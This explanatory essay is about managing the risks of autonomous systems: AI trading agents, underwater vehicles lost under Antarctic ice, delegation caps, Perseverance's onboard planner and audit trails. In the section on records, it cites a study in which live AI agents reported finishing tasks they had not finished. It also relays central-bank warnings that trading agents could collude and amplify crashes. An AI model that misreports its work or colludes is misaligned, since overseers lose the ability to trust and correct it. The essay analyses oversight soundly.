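When prices fall quickly towards a threshold that triggers a pause, traders may be rushing to sell before trading stops, or the bad news that started the fall may still be spreading. To tell which, researchers have to compare the fall with similar ones that had no threshold nearby, and large falls are rare. There is better evidence on how to design pauses than on whether they calm markets overall. It favours widely spaced thresholds, short pauses and an orderly auction afterwards. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend much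 the same, with short pauses that begin when an exchange detects a severe imbalance of orders, before the price has fallen far.

### What authorities said about AI trading agents in 2026

Central banks now worry that AI agents could reproduce these loops. At its March meeting, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole British financial system, saw little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core trading decisions. Firms held back partly because they considered such systems too hard to interpret and predict. The *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) nevertheless warns that the risks could grow quickly. It notes that a firm deciding whether to use an agent may ignore harm to others, such as making the market more prone to sharp movements.

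Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), that agents could amplify volatility in stressed markets if they respond similarly to the same triggers. She asked whether regulators need something like a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch to restrict or halt trading if malfunctioning AI models set off a crash. She raised this as a research question and did not propose a rule.

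The Bank of England is using simulated markets to study herding among AI agents. In a letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) explained that the Bank wants to learn when agents herd and whether giving them goals that reflect the public interest would reduce it. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of July identifies the project as Logos, in which agents built on language models act as portfolio managers. The Bank also wants to find out whether regulators have the information and the means of intervention to contain what many agents do together. A simulation can show that herding is possible and which designs encourage it, but not how often it would happen among real firms with money at stake.

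The warnings became sharper in November, when committee member Jonathan Hall said that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents as evidence that single agents and groups of agents are hard to control.

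Firms are still mostly cautious in their use of AI agents. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, 46 per cent of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These restrictions limit each agent, but the committee is concerned that harm could arise even if every agent works as intended. For example, agents might move many customers' deposits at once, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. The deposits are held at many separate banks, and no single exchange could pause all the withdrawals together.

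A market-wide kill switch for AI agents would also differ from today's circuit breakers, which stop buyers and sellers alike, whoever sent the orders. To stop only the agents, an exchange would have to identify which orders came from them. If agents made up a large share of buyers by then, switching them off while prices were falling would remove those buyers just when sellers needed them, as the automatic stops did in 2010.

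## Accepting a risk of loss before contact ends

Nobody can pause a vehicle under an ice shelf the way an exchange can pause trading for a few minutes, and even an abort may strand it. The main decision is therefore whether to send it at all. Before the vehicle leaves the ship, the owner has to decide how large a chance of loss is acceptable, and engineers have to estimate the actual chance.

Britain's National Oceanography Centre in Southampton made this a formal procedure after losing the vehicle Autosub2. It disappeared in February 2005 beneath the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica, under 250 metres of ice and about 15 kilometres from the shelf's edge. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, attributed the loss to a technical failure aboard the vehicle but could not identify the fault because nobody could recover the wreck. Griffiths and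 Trembanis, in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, report that the inquiry recommended a risk management strategy and a reliability analysis before each future campaign.

### Two probabilities and a decision

Brito and Griffiths describe the procedure in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*. The "responsible owner", here the centre's director, sets an acceptable probability of loss, A. The lead scientist lists the desired missions, with their distances and environments. The engineers then estimate L, the probability of losing the vehicle during those missions. If L is below A, the owner approves the missions. If L is above A, the scientist and engineers look for ways to reduce the risk and drop any missions whose risk they can't reduce.

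The acceptable risk is a purely financial figure that, according to Griffiths and Trembanis, depends on the vehicle's price and running costs, how much use the owner has already had from it, and the owner's appetite for risk.

In January 2009 the centre planned to send a newer vehicle, Autosub3, under Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica to study how warm seawater gets beneath the ice and melts it. Autosub3 was 6.7 metres long, weighed 3.6 tonnes and could travel about 400 kilometres at 1.7 metres per second. Adrian Jenkins of the British Antarctic Survey, the lead scientist, proposed a smaller and a larger set of missions, each with an alternative version in case sea ice covered the water in front of the glacier. The smallest plan had three 60-kilometre missions in open water and three under the ice shelf. The director accepted a 10 per cent chance of loss for that plan and 23 per cent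 for the largest.

### From old faults to a survival curve

The engineers could not estimate L by counting past losses. *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembanis, 2008) reports that only two vehicles had ever attempted missions under an ice shelf, and that both were lost. But the engineers had a good record of Autosub3's faults in open water, where it had always come back. So they asked experts how likely each of those faults would have been to cause a loss in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf.

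The experts' estimates of the risk depended heavily on the vehicle's surroundings. On one mission, the vehicle failed to home in on a signal and headed off in an uncontrolled direction until its operators stopped it with an acoustic command. On average, the experts put the chance that this fault would lead to a loss at 2 per cent in open water, 15 per cent under sea ice and 48 per cent under an ice shelf. These averages give more weight to experts who were more confident in their answers.

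The numbers of experts and faults differ between publications:

- The 2008 report covers 63 faults and ten outside experts. Only eight of them answered the direct question about the chance of loss, and the risk model uses their answers. The others answered a differently worded version, as did one of the eight.
- Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, refer to eight experts.
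- Brito and Griffiths start from 67 faults, because three of the centre's own experts had judged four more from trials in June 2008. Two faults during the Antarctic campaign brought the total to 69.

To turn these judgements into a risk for a given distance, the engineers adapted the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical statisticians use to estimate how long patients survive. The usual version needs a definite outcome for each case, either a death or no death. The modified version accepts a probability:

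S(r) = product, over all faults with rᵢ < r, of (1 − P(eᵢ)/nᵢ)

S(r) is the chance of surviving to distance r. For each fault, rᵢ is the distance at which it occurred, P(eᵢ) is the experts' probability that it would cause a loss, and nᵢ is the number of events in the record still at risk at that distance. Suppose a fault occurs at 5 kilometres, with 40 events at risk, and the experts give it a 50 per cent chance of causing a loss. This fault multiplies the survival estimate by 1 − 0.5/40, or 0.9875. A second fault at 20 kilometres, with 30 events at risk and a 90 per cent chance of causing a loss, multiplies it by 1 − 0.9/30, or 0.97, so the estimate after both is about 0.958.

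The experts fell into two camps, which Brito and colleagues call optimists and pessimists. They built a separate curve for each instead of averaging them. Both camps' estimates were far above what the director would accept:

| Plan | Accepted risk | Optimists' estimate | Pessimists' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, no sea ice | 10% | 26% | 56% |
| Smaller, with sea ice | 17% | 40% | 81% |
| Larger, no sea ice | 20% | 53% | 86% |
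| Larger, with sea ice | 23% | 64% | 96% |

### The monitoring distance

The shape of the optimists' curve suggested a remedy. Under an ice shelf, the chance of survival fell by about 0.10 over the first 30 kilometres but by only about 0.02 over the next 70. If the vehicle first ran for a while where the ship could recover it, many of the early faults would appear there and require only a repair.

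The benefit follows from the survival curve. To survive a total distance of m + d, the vehicle must survive the first m kilometres and then another d:

S(m + d) = S(m) × (chance of surviving d more, having survived m)

Dividing both sides by S(m) gives

chance of surviving d more = S(m + d) / S(m)

With m = 30 and d = 70, this is roughly 0.88/0.90, or 0.98. Without the monitored run, the chance of surviving 70 kilometres is about 0.89, so monitoring cuts the risk of loss from about 11 per cent to 2 per cent.

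This works only if faults become rarer as a run goes on. If the vehicle were equally likely to fail in every kilometre, S(m + d)/S(m) would equal S(d), and the monitored run would not improve its chance of surviving the distance d that follows. A falling failure rate is plausible for bad connections and mistakes in preparation, but less so for parts that wear out.

The engineers also redesigned a motor-driven part that had failed on an earlier mission, and removed that mission's faults from the record. A monitoring distance of 25 kilometres still left the two larger plans with risks of loss of 30 and 39 per cent. Brito and colleagues therefore calculated the shortest distance that would bring each plan down to its accepted risk. The distance was 28 kilometres for the smaller plan, or 33 with sea ice, and 43 kilometres for the larger plan, or 48 with sea ice. At Autosub3's speed, 48 kilometres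 takes nearly eight hours of expensive ship time, so they did not use the longest distance for every plan.

They made these calculations only for the optimists, who were two of the eight experts in the case of the ice shelf. The plans met the director's limits if those two were right, but the combined estimate from the other six was much higher.

### The collision under Pine Island Glacier

When the ship arrived in January 2009 there was, unusually, no sea ice, so the team began with the smaller plan, intending to go on to the larger one. After a test run, Autosub3 completed three successful missions, each going 30 kilometres under the ice and back. The next, mission 431, was supposed to go 60 kilometres in. At 55 kilometres the vehicle's collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice. Although damaged, it ended the mission early and returned on its own to the meeting point in open water.

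Autosub3 had also discovered a ridge about 300 metres high on a seabed that the planners had assumed was fairly flat. Jenkins asked for two more missions to study the ridge, each covering about 100 kilometres under the ice. The team could repair the damage, but had to decide whether the new risk was acceptable. Three of the centre's own experts judged that a fault like the one on mission 431 had a 58 per cent chance of causing a loss. Brito and Griffiths added the fault to the model and estimated the risk at about 5 per cent for each mission, or 9 per cent for the two together, with a monitoring distance of 48 kilometres. The director approved both missions. Autosub3 completed them after another test run, and by the end of the campaign it had travelled 510 kilometres under the ice.

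Those estimates seem too low for the missions as described. The updated curve, a smooth type called a Weibull curve, was

S(r) = exp(−(r/3055)^0.5716)

which gives S(48) = 0.911, S(100) = 0.868 and S(148) = 0.838. The published 5 per cent matches 1 − S(100)/S(48), which treats the 48 monitored kilometres as part of the 100. If the vehicle runs 48 kilometres first and then 100 under the ice, the risk is 1 − S(148)/S(48), or about 8 per cent for each mission and 15 per cent for both. The director might have accepted that too, having allowed 20 per cent for the whole of the larger plan, but it would have been a different decision.

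It is also unclear whether the vehicle ran the full monitoring distance. The first of the two missions covered 157 kilometres and went 55 kilometres in and back out, which leaves at most 47 kilometres outside the ice, including the journey back to the ship. The 27-kilometre test run may have made up any shortfall.

### What Ran did alone, and how it disappeared

In 2022, the University of Gothenburg's underwater vehicle Ran travelled 1,000 kilometres under the Dotson Ice Shelf over 27 days, in separate missions because its battery lasts for about 300 kilometres. The team took a different precaution, making these missions harder in stages and starting near the seabed and outside the ice, according to the university's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*. The early stages of this approach test the vehicle, as a monitored run does, and also gather information about the place it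 is going to.

*Swirls and scoops* (Wåhlin, Alley and colleagues, 2024) reports that on three early missions, Ran followed the seabed and measured the depth of the ice above it with a long-range sonar. The team used the results to plan safe routes closer to the ice. On each mapping mission, Ran dived to the seabed before reaching the shelf, followed it under the ice, rose to survey the ice, and then returned to the seabed for the journey out. It stayed near the seabed or the ice because it navigated by measuring its speed against a solid surface within 100 metres. When it passed under a deep crack, it could lose track of the ice, and its estimated position could then be wrong by up to 300 metres.

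The vehicle worked under the ice without live contact for more than 24 hours at a time, according to the National Oceanography Centre (2024). Four successful mapping missions covered 140 square kilometres of the ice's underside and reached up to 17 kilometres in. Many other dives achieved less. Wåhlin and colleagues report in their slides that the vehicle travelled 1,075 kilometres under the ice in total, and they describe only half of that distance as successful.

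The team returned in early 2024 to repeat the surveys. By then Ran had completed more than 40 missions under ice. It made one repeat dive beneath Dotson before failing to appear at the meeting point at the end of the expedition's last planned mission. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration dates the disappearance to the first weekend of February, though other accounts give January. The ship broke off its journey home to search with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones, but found nothing.

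Nobody knows where Ran stopped or whether the first problem was in the vehicle or its surroundings. Anna Wåhlin, who led the project, suspects that it ran into trouble and something then prevented it from getting out. Any records of the last dive are still on board, so the team has even less to learn from than Knight Capital or the NEAR engineers had.

Its replacement, Ran II, is due for delivery this winter. It will have "more robust decision support for emergencies" and better navigation, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*. These upgrades make sense whatever caused the loss, but neither that article nor the manufacturer Kongsberg's *New HUGIN for the University of Gothenburg to Replace "Ran"* links them to a known cause.

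### How far to trust the estimate

Critics of the Autosub analyses objected that the estimated risk of loss depended on speculative judgement, at first that of Griffiths alone, who worked closely with the vehicle's developers. The centre responded by bringing in outside experts, training them briefly and asking them to give written reasons for their judgements. These reasons showed, for instance, that two experts had rated a loose rudder as dangerous because they assumed nobody had noticed it, when the crew had found and fixed it before launch. Brito and colleagues made 16 recommendations, most of them for experts to reconsider particular answers, but calculated the risks from the original answers.

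The risk remained uncertain after eight outside experts assessed it. The most optimistic expert put the average probability that a fault would cause a loss under an ice shelf at 7 per cent, and the most pessimistic put it at 39 per cent. The experts' overall results were fairly close to Griffiths's, which were 33 to 48 per cent for the smallest plan. That is mildly reassuring, although one expert had relied on Griffiths's earlier work for some answers.

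Another criticism was that the statistics came from a single vehicle. Griffiths and Trembanis reply that a thorough study of one vehicle's history has value. They have a point, because other vehicles would have been a poor guide. As far as they knew in 2007, one manufacturer had produced about 150 vehicles without a loss, while the developers of Seaglider, another type, had lost eight of their first ten. But a single vehicle's history is short and becomes less relevant each time engineers change the vehicle.

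Unfamiliar terrain is the harder problem. The survival curve includes only past faults, and all of Autosub3's faults before 2009 happened in open water. A monitored run in open water can reveal a bad connector, but it can't show how well collision avoidance will work near the underside of a glacier. The team updated the model after the collision on mission 431, which worked only because the vehicle came back.

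A later paper, *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss*, describes how to adapt the experts' judgements to new conditions without asking them again. For missions under sea ice, the method adjusts the chance of loss for the thickness and extent of the ice and for the ship's ability to break through it. It still needs a starting case similar to the new one and rough knowledge of the expected conditions. Ran's early missions supplied such knowledge directly, but Ran was still lost two years later.

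The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing options, such as a repair or a longer monitored run, than for giving exact odds. Autosub3's safe return doesn't show which group of experts was right, since a vehicle with a 50 per cent chance of loss would still return half the time.

Such rough odds are tolerable partly because the owner mainly risks its own property. Nobody is on board, and the owner can put a price on the vehicle. Ran cost 38 million Swedish kronor, so at that price a 20 per cent risk of losing a similar vehicle means an expected loss of 7.6 million. Wåhlin said that the team had known they were likely to lose Ran one day, and that she preferred this to leaving it in a garage. Others shared the cost, including the foundation that paid for Ran, the insurer, and the donor who is helping to replace it, but they had chosen to take part. A calculation based on the vehicle's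 price and how much risk the owner will accept leaves out people who have not chosen to take part, such as the crew of a boat that a vehicle might hit in coastal waters.

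## How wide to set the limits and when to widen them

An owner who has accepted some risk of loss still has to decide how much to leave to the machine. Tight limits keep the machine from acting on information available only on the spot, such as the temperature of a motor on Mars, while loose limits allow more errors. Economists have studied this trade-off in organisations since 1977, when Bengt Holmström modelled a superior who sets bounds and a better-informed subordinate who chooses within them.

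### The best cap for a biased manager

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company expanding into a new market. Head office controls the budget. The local manager knows how much investment the market justifies but wants to spend more in order to run a bigger business.

In the standard version of the model, the right amount, θ, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The manager knows θ and wants to spend θ + b. Head office knows the bias, b, but not θ. It can't correct the bias with bonuses, so all it can do is restrict the amounts the manager may choose. Its loss is the squared error:

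loss = (amount spent − θ)²

If the manager has full freedom, spending is always b too high and the loss is always b². If head office orders a fixed amount instead, the best choice is ½, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With a bias of 0.3, the loss under full freedom is 0.09, so the bias does slightly more harm than the manager's knowledge does good.

A cap does better than either. Under a cap c, the manager spends θ + b until that sum reaches c, and spends c for any higher θ. The cap therefore takes effect when θ is above c − b, and those values of θ have an average of (c − b + 1)/2. Since head office can't tell them apart, it wants the capped amount to equal their average:

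c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b

Ball and Gao (2023) state the general form of this condition in *Benefiting from Bias*: the cap should be the amount the superior would choose knowing only that the cap has taken effect.

With this cap, the manager is free while θ is below 1 − 2b, and the loss there is b². Over the remaining range, which has a width of 2b, the error runs evenly from b too high to b too low, so the average loss is only b²/3. The total is

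expected loss = (1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3

For a bias of 0.3, the best cap is 0.7 and the expected loss is 0.054.

| Bias | Best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with a fixed order | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The cap beats both extremes because it uses the manager's knowledge when θ is low and removes the bias, on average, when θ is high. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that no other rule does better in this case, even one that involves chance. The cap falls as the bias grows, and when the bias reaches 0.5, the manager has no choice left.

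Head office may misjudge the bias. If it sets the cap at 0.7 and the true bias is only 0.1, the expected loss is 0.015, compared with 0.009 under the best cap. If it sets the cap at 0.9 and the true bias is 0.3, the loss is 0.063, compared with 0.054. Head office therefore has a reason to gather evidence about the subordinate and adjust the cap accordingly.

### When a single cap is the wrong rule

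The result depends on knowing the direction of the bias. A cap does not correct a manager who spends too little. Laussel and Long (2019) study politicians whose preferences voters don't fully know, and find that a constitution should set both a floor and a cap. In *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026), the bias can change direction with circumstances. If the subordinate's preferred choice goes from too low to too high as θ rises, the best rule leaves the subordinate free near the point where both sides agree. Uncertainty about an AI system can be more basic. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who does not know whether the system wants to help or to do harm.

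The shape of the best rule also depends on how often each situation arises. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with only two situations, which are equally likely. The superior wants 0.4 in one and 0.9 in the other, while the subordinate wants 0.5 and 1. If the superior permits only 0.4 and 0.9, the subordinate picks the nearer one each time, and the superior's loss is zero. No cap can achieve this, because a cap high enough to allow 0.9 also allows 0.5. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) compares such gaps between permitted choices to the instructions that judges give juries. A jury that is unsure about a murder charge might compromise on manslaughter, so the judge forbids a manslaughter conviction unless the jurors agree that the defendant committed manslaughter.

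If head office has no idea how often each value of θ occurs, it may prefer to judge a rule by its worst case. He and colleagues show that, for a bias of up to one half, no fixed set of permitted amounts beats full freedom by this measure. With a bias of 0.3, the cap of 0.7 has the same worst loss as full freedom, 0.09, because at θ = 1 the manager spends 0.3 too little. Choosing the rule at random can help. For a bias of one half, they fix spending at ¼ with probability one third, and otherwise allow any amount from ½ to 1. These two rules do badly at different values of θ, so the worst expected loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. Jia finds that a randomly drawn cap is best when the superior knows only the average of θ and the bias is smaller than that average, but concedes that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon in practice.

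The standard model also covers only one decision. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) considers a subordinate who makes two, with the same bias in each. If the bias is 2/3, separate caps leave no room for discretion. But the superior can fix the total of the two decisions and let the subordinate divide it, because a subordinate who wants to overspend equally on two projects has no reason to favour either. In this example, fixing only the total halves the expected loss compared with two fixed orders, from 1/6 to 1/12. A firm-wide trading cap also leaves open how the total is divided among desks.

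Squared error is also a simplification, because the penalty rises only gradually with the size of the mistake. A rover that goes slightly too far may fall off a ledge, so engineers would keep it well back from the edge even if it drove a good deal less on average.

### Perseverance's planner, from half an hour to a full day

JPL's engineers faced a similar problem with the Perseverance rover. They used to give each activity a fixed start time and a generous duration, because they couldn't predict exactly how long it would take or how cold the motors would be. Activities often finished early, and the rover then wasted energy sitting idle, because its battery drains whenever its computer is awake.

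The rover's onboard planner can use the actual temperature, battery charge and progress of the work to schedule activities. Engineers and scientists still choose the activities and set the times within which each may run. The planner reschedules within those limits when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, or when one ends early or late. Its designers estimated that each round of scheduling would take less than 30 seconds, and they added a throttle so that frequent rescheduling can't leave other software without enough computing time.

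Development of the Mars 2020 rover's planner began in 2016, and formal testing began in October 2021. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, report 182 completed test cases and 59 problem reports from testing. By then the rover had worked on Mars for about 500 Martian days, so the team could convert real plans into the new format and test the planner on them. The team did this instead of running a formal set of tests under randomly varied conditions, which Reich and Chien say would have been critical if the planner had gone into use at landing, when no real plans existed.

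The team then handed over control in stages, which Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes as "crawl, walk, run":

| Stage | What the planner controlled | What limited the risk |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, about 30 minutes | Scheduling, early and late starts, stopping activities that ran too long | Dummy activities that moved no mechanisms |
| Second trial | Also radio contacts, sleeping, waking and heating | Still only dummy activities |
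| Third trial, one Martian day | Real scientific and engineering work | Engineers prepared the plan well in advance |
| Routine use from 5 October 2023 | Start times and durations | The order of activities stayed fixed |
| Later routine use | Also the order, longer drives and optional activities | Engineers' constraints on time, energy and order |

The three trials took place on Mars between May and July 2023. Like Autosub3's monitored run in open water, the first two could reveal faults while the consequences were still small. In August, the team rehearsed whole planning days with a full working copy of the rover on Earth. More than 150 staff took a training course, and for about six months a specialist in the planner joined each day's team.

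The fixed order in the first stage of routine use was a deliberately tight limit. Activities could run longer or shorter and start earlier or later, but they could not change order. This arrangement saved much of the energy the team had hoped to save, but it also prevented the planner from using spare time for something else. Once operators trusted the system, their main aim was therefore to lift the restriction.

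Under the wider rules, the rover can start a drive as soon as its motors are warm and continue until it reaches a cut-off time or its battery runs too low. Scientists can also add optional activities that run only if there is enough time and energy. One of these, filming dust devils, ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that 96 per cent of optional activities ran successfully over more than 300 Martian days, adding about 7.7 per cent to the planned work.

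By 29 January 2025, the planner had carried out 257 plans covering 429 Martian days, with 6,917 rounds of scheduling. Staff had filed 25 anomaly reports related to the new system, out of 159 for the whole mission. None forced the team back to the old method, though the team returned to it for a software update and while the Sun blocked contact with Mars.

Most of the 25 reports concerned problems that people caught on the ground. Six involved activities that failed. The team attributed more than half of these to the way it had described the rover's heating to the planner, and only one or two to the planner's own software. The heating data came from new scripts that still needed manual checking. Earth Observing-1's model had a similar weakness.

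### Features that stayed switched off

The team has never switched on several of the planner's features and does not plan to. These include lengthening activities to fill spare time, aiming for a preferred start time, and optimising the amount of data collected. According to Waldram, the reasons varied, but in every case the benefit did not justify the work of testing the feature and preparing staff to use it.

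Each new freedom multiplies the situations that engineers have to test, but the delegation model assumes that checking a wider range of choices takes no effort. The rover's planner revises its schedule about 16 times on an average Martian day, and each revision can lead to a different sequence of activities. A feature that saves a few minutes may take weeks to test, and may make the rover's behaviour harder to reconstruct when something goes wrong.

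Some hardware also needed tighter limits than the rest. Switching a heater on the sample-handling arm puts extra load on the arm, so the team keeps the rover awake across several activities, even though the planner would normally let it sleep. Another instrument can't tolerate flexible heating because its safe temperature range is too narrow.

The team did not want to keep the old method for difficult cases, because staff could have made mistakes switching between two systems. It therefore set a minimum standard that the planner had to meet for every kind of work, and added special rules where necessary.

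### Driving beyond the first limits

Perseverance's driving software is separate from the planner, and engineers have widened its limits too. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives driving figures up to 11 December 2025, when the rover had driven about 42.3 kilometres. Only 75 per cent of the driving was in the mode in which the rover steers around obstacles by itself. In another 23 per cent, it followed the path sent from Earth, so the usual figure of over 90 per cent autonomous driving seems to rest on a broad definition.

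When the Perseverance rover landed, engineers had set its software to avoid slopes steeper than 16 degrees. They based that limit on the worst performance of a test version of the Curiosity rover in pure sand. The limit caused little trouble for three years on the floor of Jezero Crater. Then, in March 2024, Perseverance reached steeper and rockier ground, and for two months it could not steer itself at all.

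A team revised the limits, including the maximum tilt, after checking in simulations that the changes would not affect overall performance. During the climb out of the crater, which ended that December, Perseverance became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes steeper than 20 degrees with autonomous navigation. The original limit was probably reasonable when nobody knew how the rover would handle the ground, and it caused few problems until the terrain changed.

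New driving software brought further changes in August 2025. The engineers could not finish testing it in time because they had removed some of the test rover's wheel motors for another purpose. They finished testing the changes they couldn't disable and sent the other new features to Mars switched off, to be enabled only after testing. This let the software arrive on schedule without giving the rover untested freedoms.

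### What 257 plans without a return prove

Operators often widen limits because nothing has gone wrong so far. Statistics can show how much such a record proves. Let p be the probability that a plan fails, and suppose that plans are comparable and fail independently of one another. The chance of no failures in n plans is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

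(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. For 257 plans, the bound is about 1.2 per cent per plan. At that rate, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next 257 plans. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't establish that from the record alone.

The bound falls slowly. Chien's later count of 384 plans by 25 September 2025, still with no forced return to the old method, lowers it to about 0.8 per cent. To reach 0.1 per cent, the team would need 3,000 plans without a failure, or about 15 years at the rate of the first 16 months. (The shortcut works badly for very small numbers. For the two drives that Claude planned, the exact formula gives a bound of 78 per cent.)

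The 6,917 rounds of scheduling are much weaker evidence than 6,917 independent trials. Each plan averaged about 27 rounds, which shared the same instructions, software and description of the rover, so one mistake in that description could affect them all. Using 6,917 as n would therefore give a bound that is too low, at 0.04 per cent.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The zero refers only to forced returns to the old method, which the team had good reasons to avoid. If the six reports of failed activities came from six different plans, the observed rate of that kind of failure was about 2.3 per cent. The planner and its human checkers also achieved this record together. It doesn't support removing the checks, because people on the ground caught most of the problems.

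New software weakens the inference because earlier plans did not test it. The 257 plans seem to include both stages of routine use, and a plan with a fixed order is little evidence about what happens when the planner can rearrange activities. An engineer who wants a bound for the new version alone has to start counting again, and after 30 clean plans the bound is still about 10 per cent. The same applies to a company that replaces the model behind an AI agent. Even a small change can matter, as when Maimone and colleagues describe how new settings, meant to stop the rover's brakes from engaging too abruptly, caused a series of motor faults on easy ground.

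New terrain has a similar effect. Perseverance measures its progress by comparing photographs taken as it moves, and this had worked in 99.83 per cent of attempts by December 2025. Yet 34 of the failures (42 per cent) occurred on a single 75-metre stretch, where the ground was so featureless that the software couldn't find anything to track. Failures per metre were about 400 times as frequent there as on the rest of the route. More successes on rocky ground would not have revealed this weakness.

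Severe failures are the hardest to assess from a clean record. A 1.2 per cent chance per plan of losing a day's work is easy to accept, but at the same rate, there would be an even chance of losing the rover within about 60 plans. Engineers can't wait for enough trials to rule that out, so they need other evidence, such as knowledge of what the hardware can survive. On the third drive across the featureless stretch, the rover's engineers switched off the usual protection and required only one successful position check every 20 metres. They chose that distance because, according to the design specifications, the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward.

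## Reviewing the record and deciding who answers for it

Engineers who widen a machine's limits rely on a record of what it did before. They use the record to improve the next run, but reviewers can also use it to reverse an action, deter misconduct or establish who is responsible for harm. Each use has its own requirements.

People can reverse an action only if they find it in time and have control over what it changed. An exchange can cancel a trade, but nobody could replace the fuel the NEAR spacecraft wasted. To improve the next run, people need evidence of what caused the problem, and that run must be similar enough for the lesson to apply.

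Deterrence takes a person or company that can foresee a penalty. In the usual economic model, misconduct doesn't pay if

chance of detection × penalty > gain

If a firm gains $10,000 from a forbidden trade and the chance of detection is 4 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $250,000 to deter the firm. A fine can't deter a trading program, so it works only by deterring the people who build and run the program.

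A person or organisation can be held responsible for an action only if the action can be linked to them and they already had a relevant duty. Investigators could trace Knight Capital's losses to one technician's mistake, but the SEC faulted the firm because it had no procedure for checking the software installation.

### What a usable record contains

An audit trail is a time-stamped record from which people can reconstruct a sequence of actions and their causes. For a spacecraft's automatic protection, JPL requires the record to show, at minimum, which monitors and responses were active and when. JPL considers it "desirable" to include the measurement that set off the response. Another goal is to send "high water marks", which show how close each monitor came to tripping.

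These optional items can be the most useful. Under Earth Observing-1's 19-minute limit, the record shows no violation whether an instrument ran for 10 minutes or for 18 minutes and 50 seconds, but only the longer run is a warning. A routine comparison of peak readings with alarm thresholds would have made the jolt in NEAR's first engine burn much harder to overlook.

The record also has to survive the failure it is meant to explain, and much of NEAR's did not. JPL requires a spacecraft to record engineering data before, during and after a protective response, and forbids the response from overwriting diagnostic data.

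Reviewers also need evidence beyond the machine's own account of its work. Baum and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), a study in which some live AI agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they hadn't. A log made up of such reports would record unfinished tasks as finished.

### Rerunning a decision

A schedule from the Perseverance rover's onboard planner shows what the planner chose but not why. The planner revised its schedule between 5 and 55 times a Martian day, trying many versions each time. Sending a record of every step to Earth would use too much of the rover's radio capacity.

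The rover instead sends a snapshot of the whole schedule, with the state of each activity and the conditions at the start and end. On Earth, a tool called test_gen reruns the planner's scheduling code from the recorded starting conditions. According to Reich and Chien, this gives engineers a full trace of the scheduling steps and reconstructs the planner's estimates of energy, peak power and claims on shared resources.

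The method saves space because engineers store the inputs to a decision and recompute the rest. It works only if they have every input that mattered and the same version of the code, and if the same inputs always produce the same result. A program that makes random choices has to record those too. A rerun can also fail to reproduce a fault that depends on timing. The Remote Agent's fault on Deep Space 1 depended on which of two parts of the software reached a certain point first, and thousands of such races on the ground had not produced it.

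### The audit trail of the American stock market

Trading regulators have to combine records from many firms. For decades they sent brokers paper questionnaires called "blue sheets", which they later replaced with an electronic version. Both versions covered only completed trades, but regulators also need to see cancelled orders to detect spoofing.

On 26 May 2010, 20 days after the Flash Crash, the SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) covering all exchanges, but it was not fully in place until July 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes its current scope. Exchanges and brokers report when an order originates, where they send it, and whether anyone changes, cancels or executes it. Each firm attaches its own identifier to the order, and the system links these identifiers to trace the order from start to finish.

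The CAT covers American shares and share options but not futures, so it would have missed the E-mini sales that began the Flash Crash. The requirement for it to collect customers' names and addresses ended in January 2026 because of concerns about privacy and security. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades across several brokers, but they have to ask the brokers who the customer is.

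The CAT is also slow. Regulators receive the final chains at 8 a.m. on the fifth day after a trade, which is too late to stop a crash but usually soon enough for a reconstruction. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) ended the routine delivery of provisional chains, which used to arrive the day after the trade, though the SEC can still request them. The same changes make data more than three years old subject to deletion, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026).

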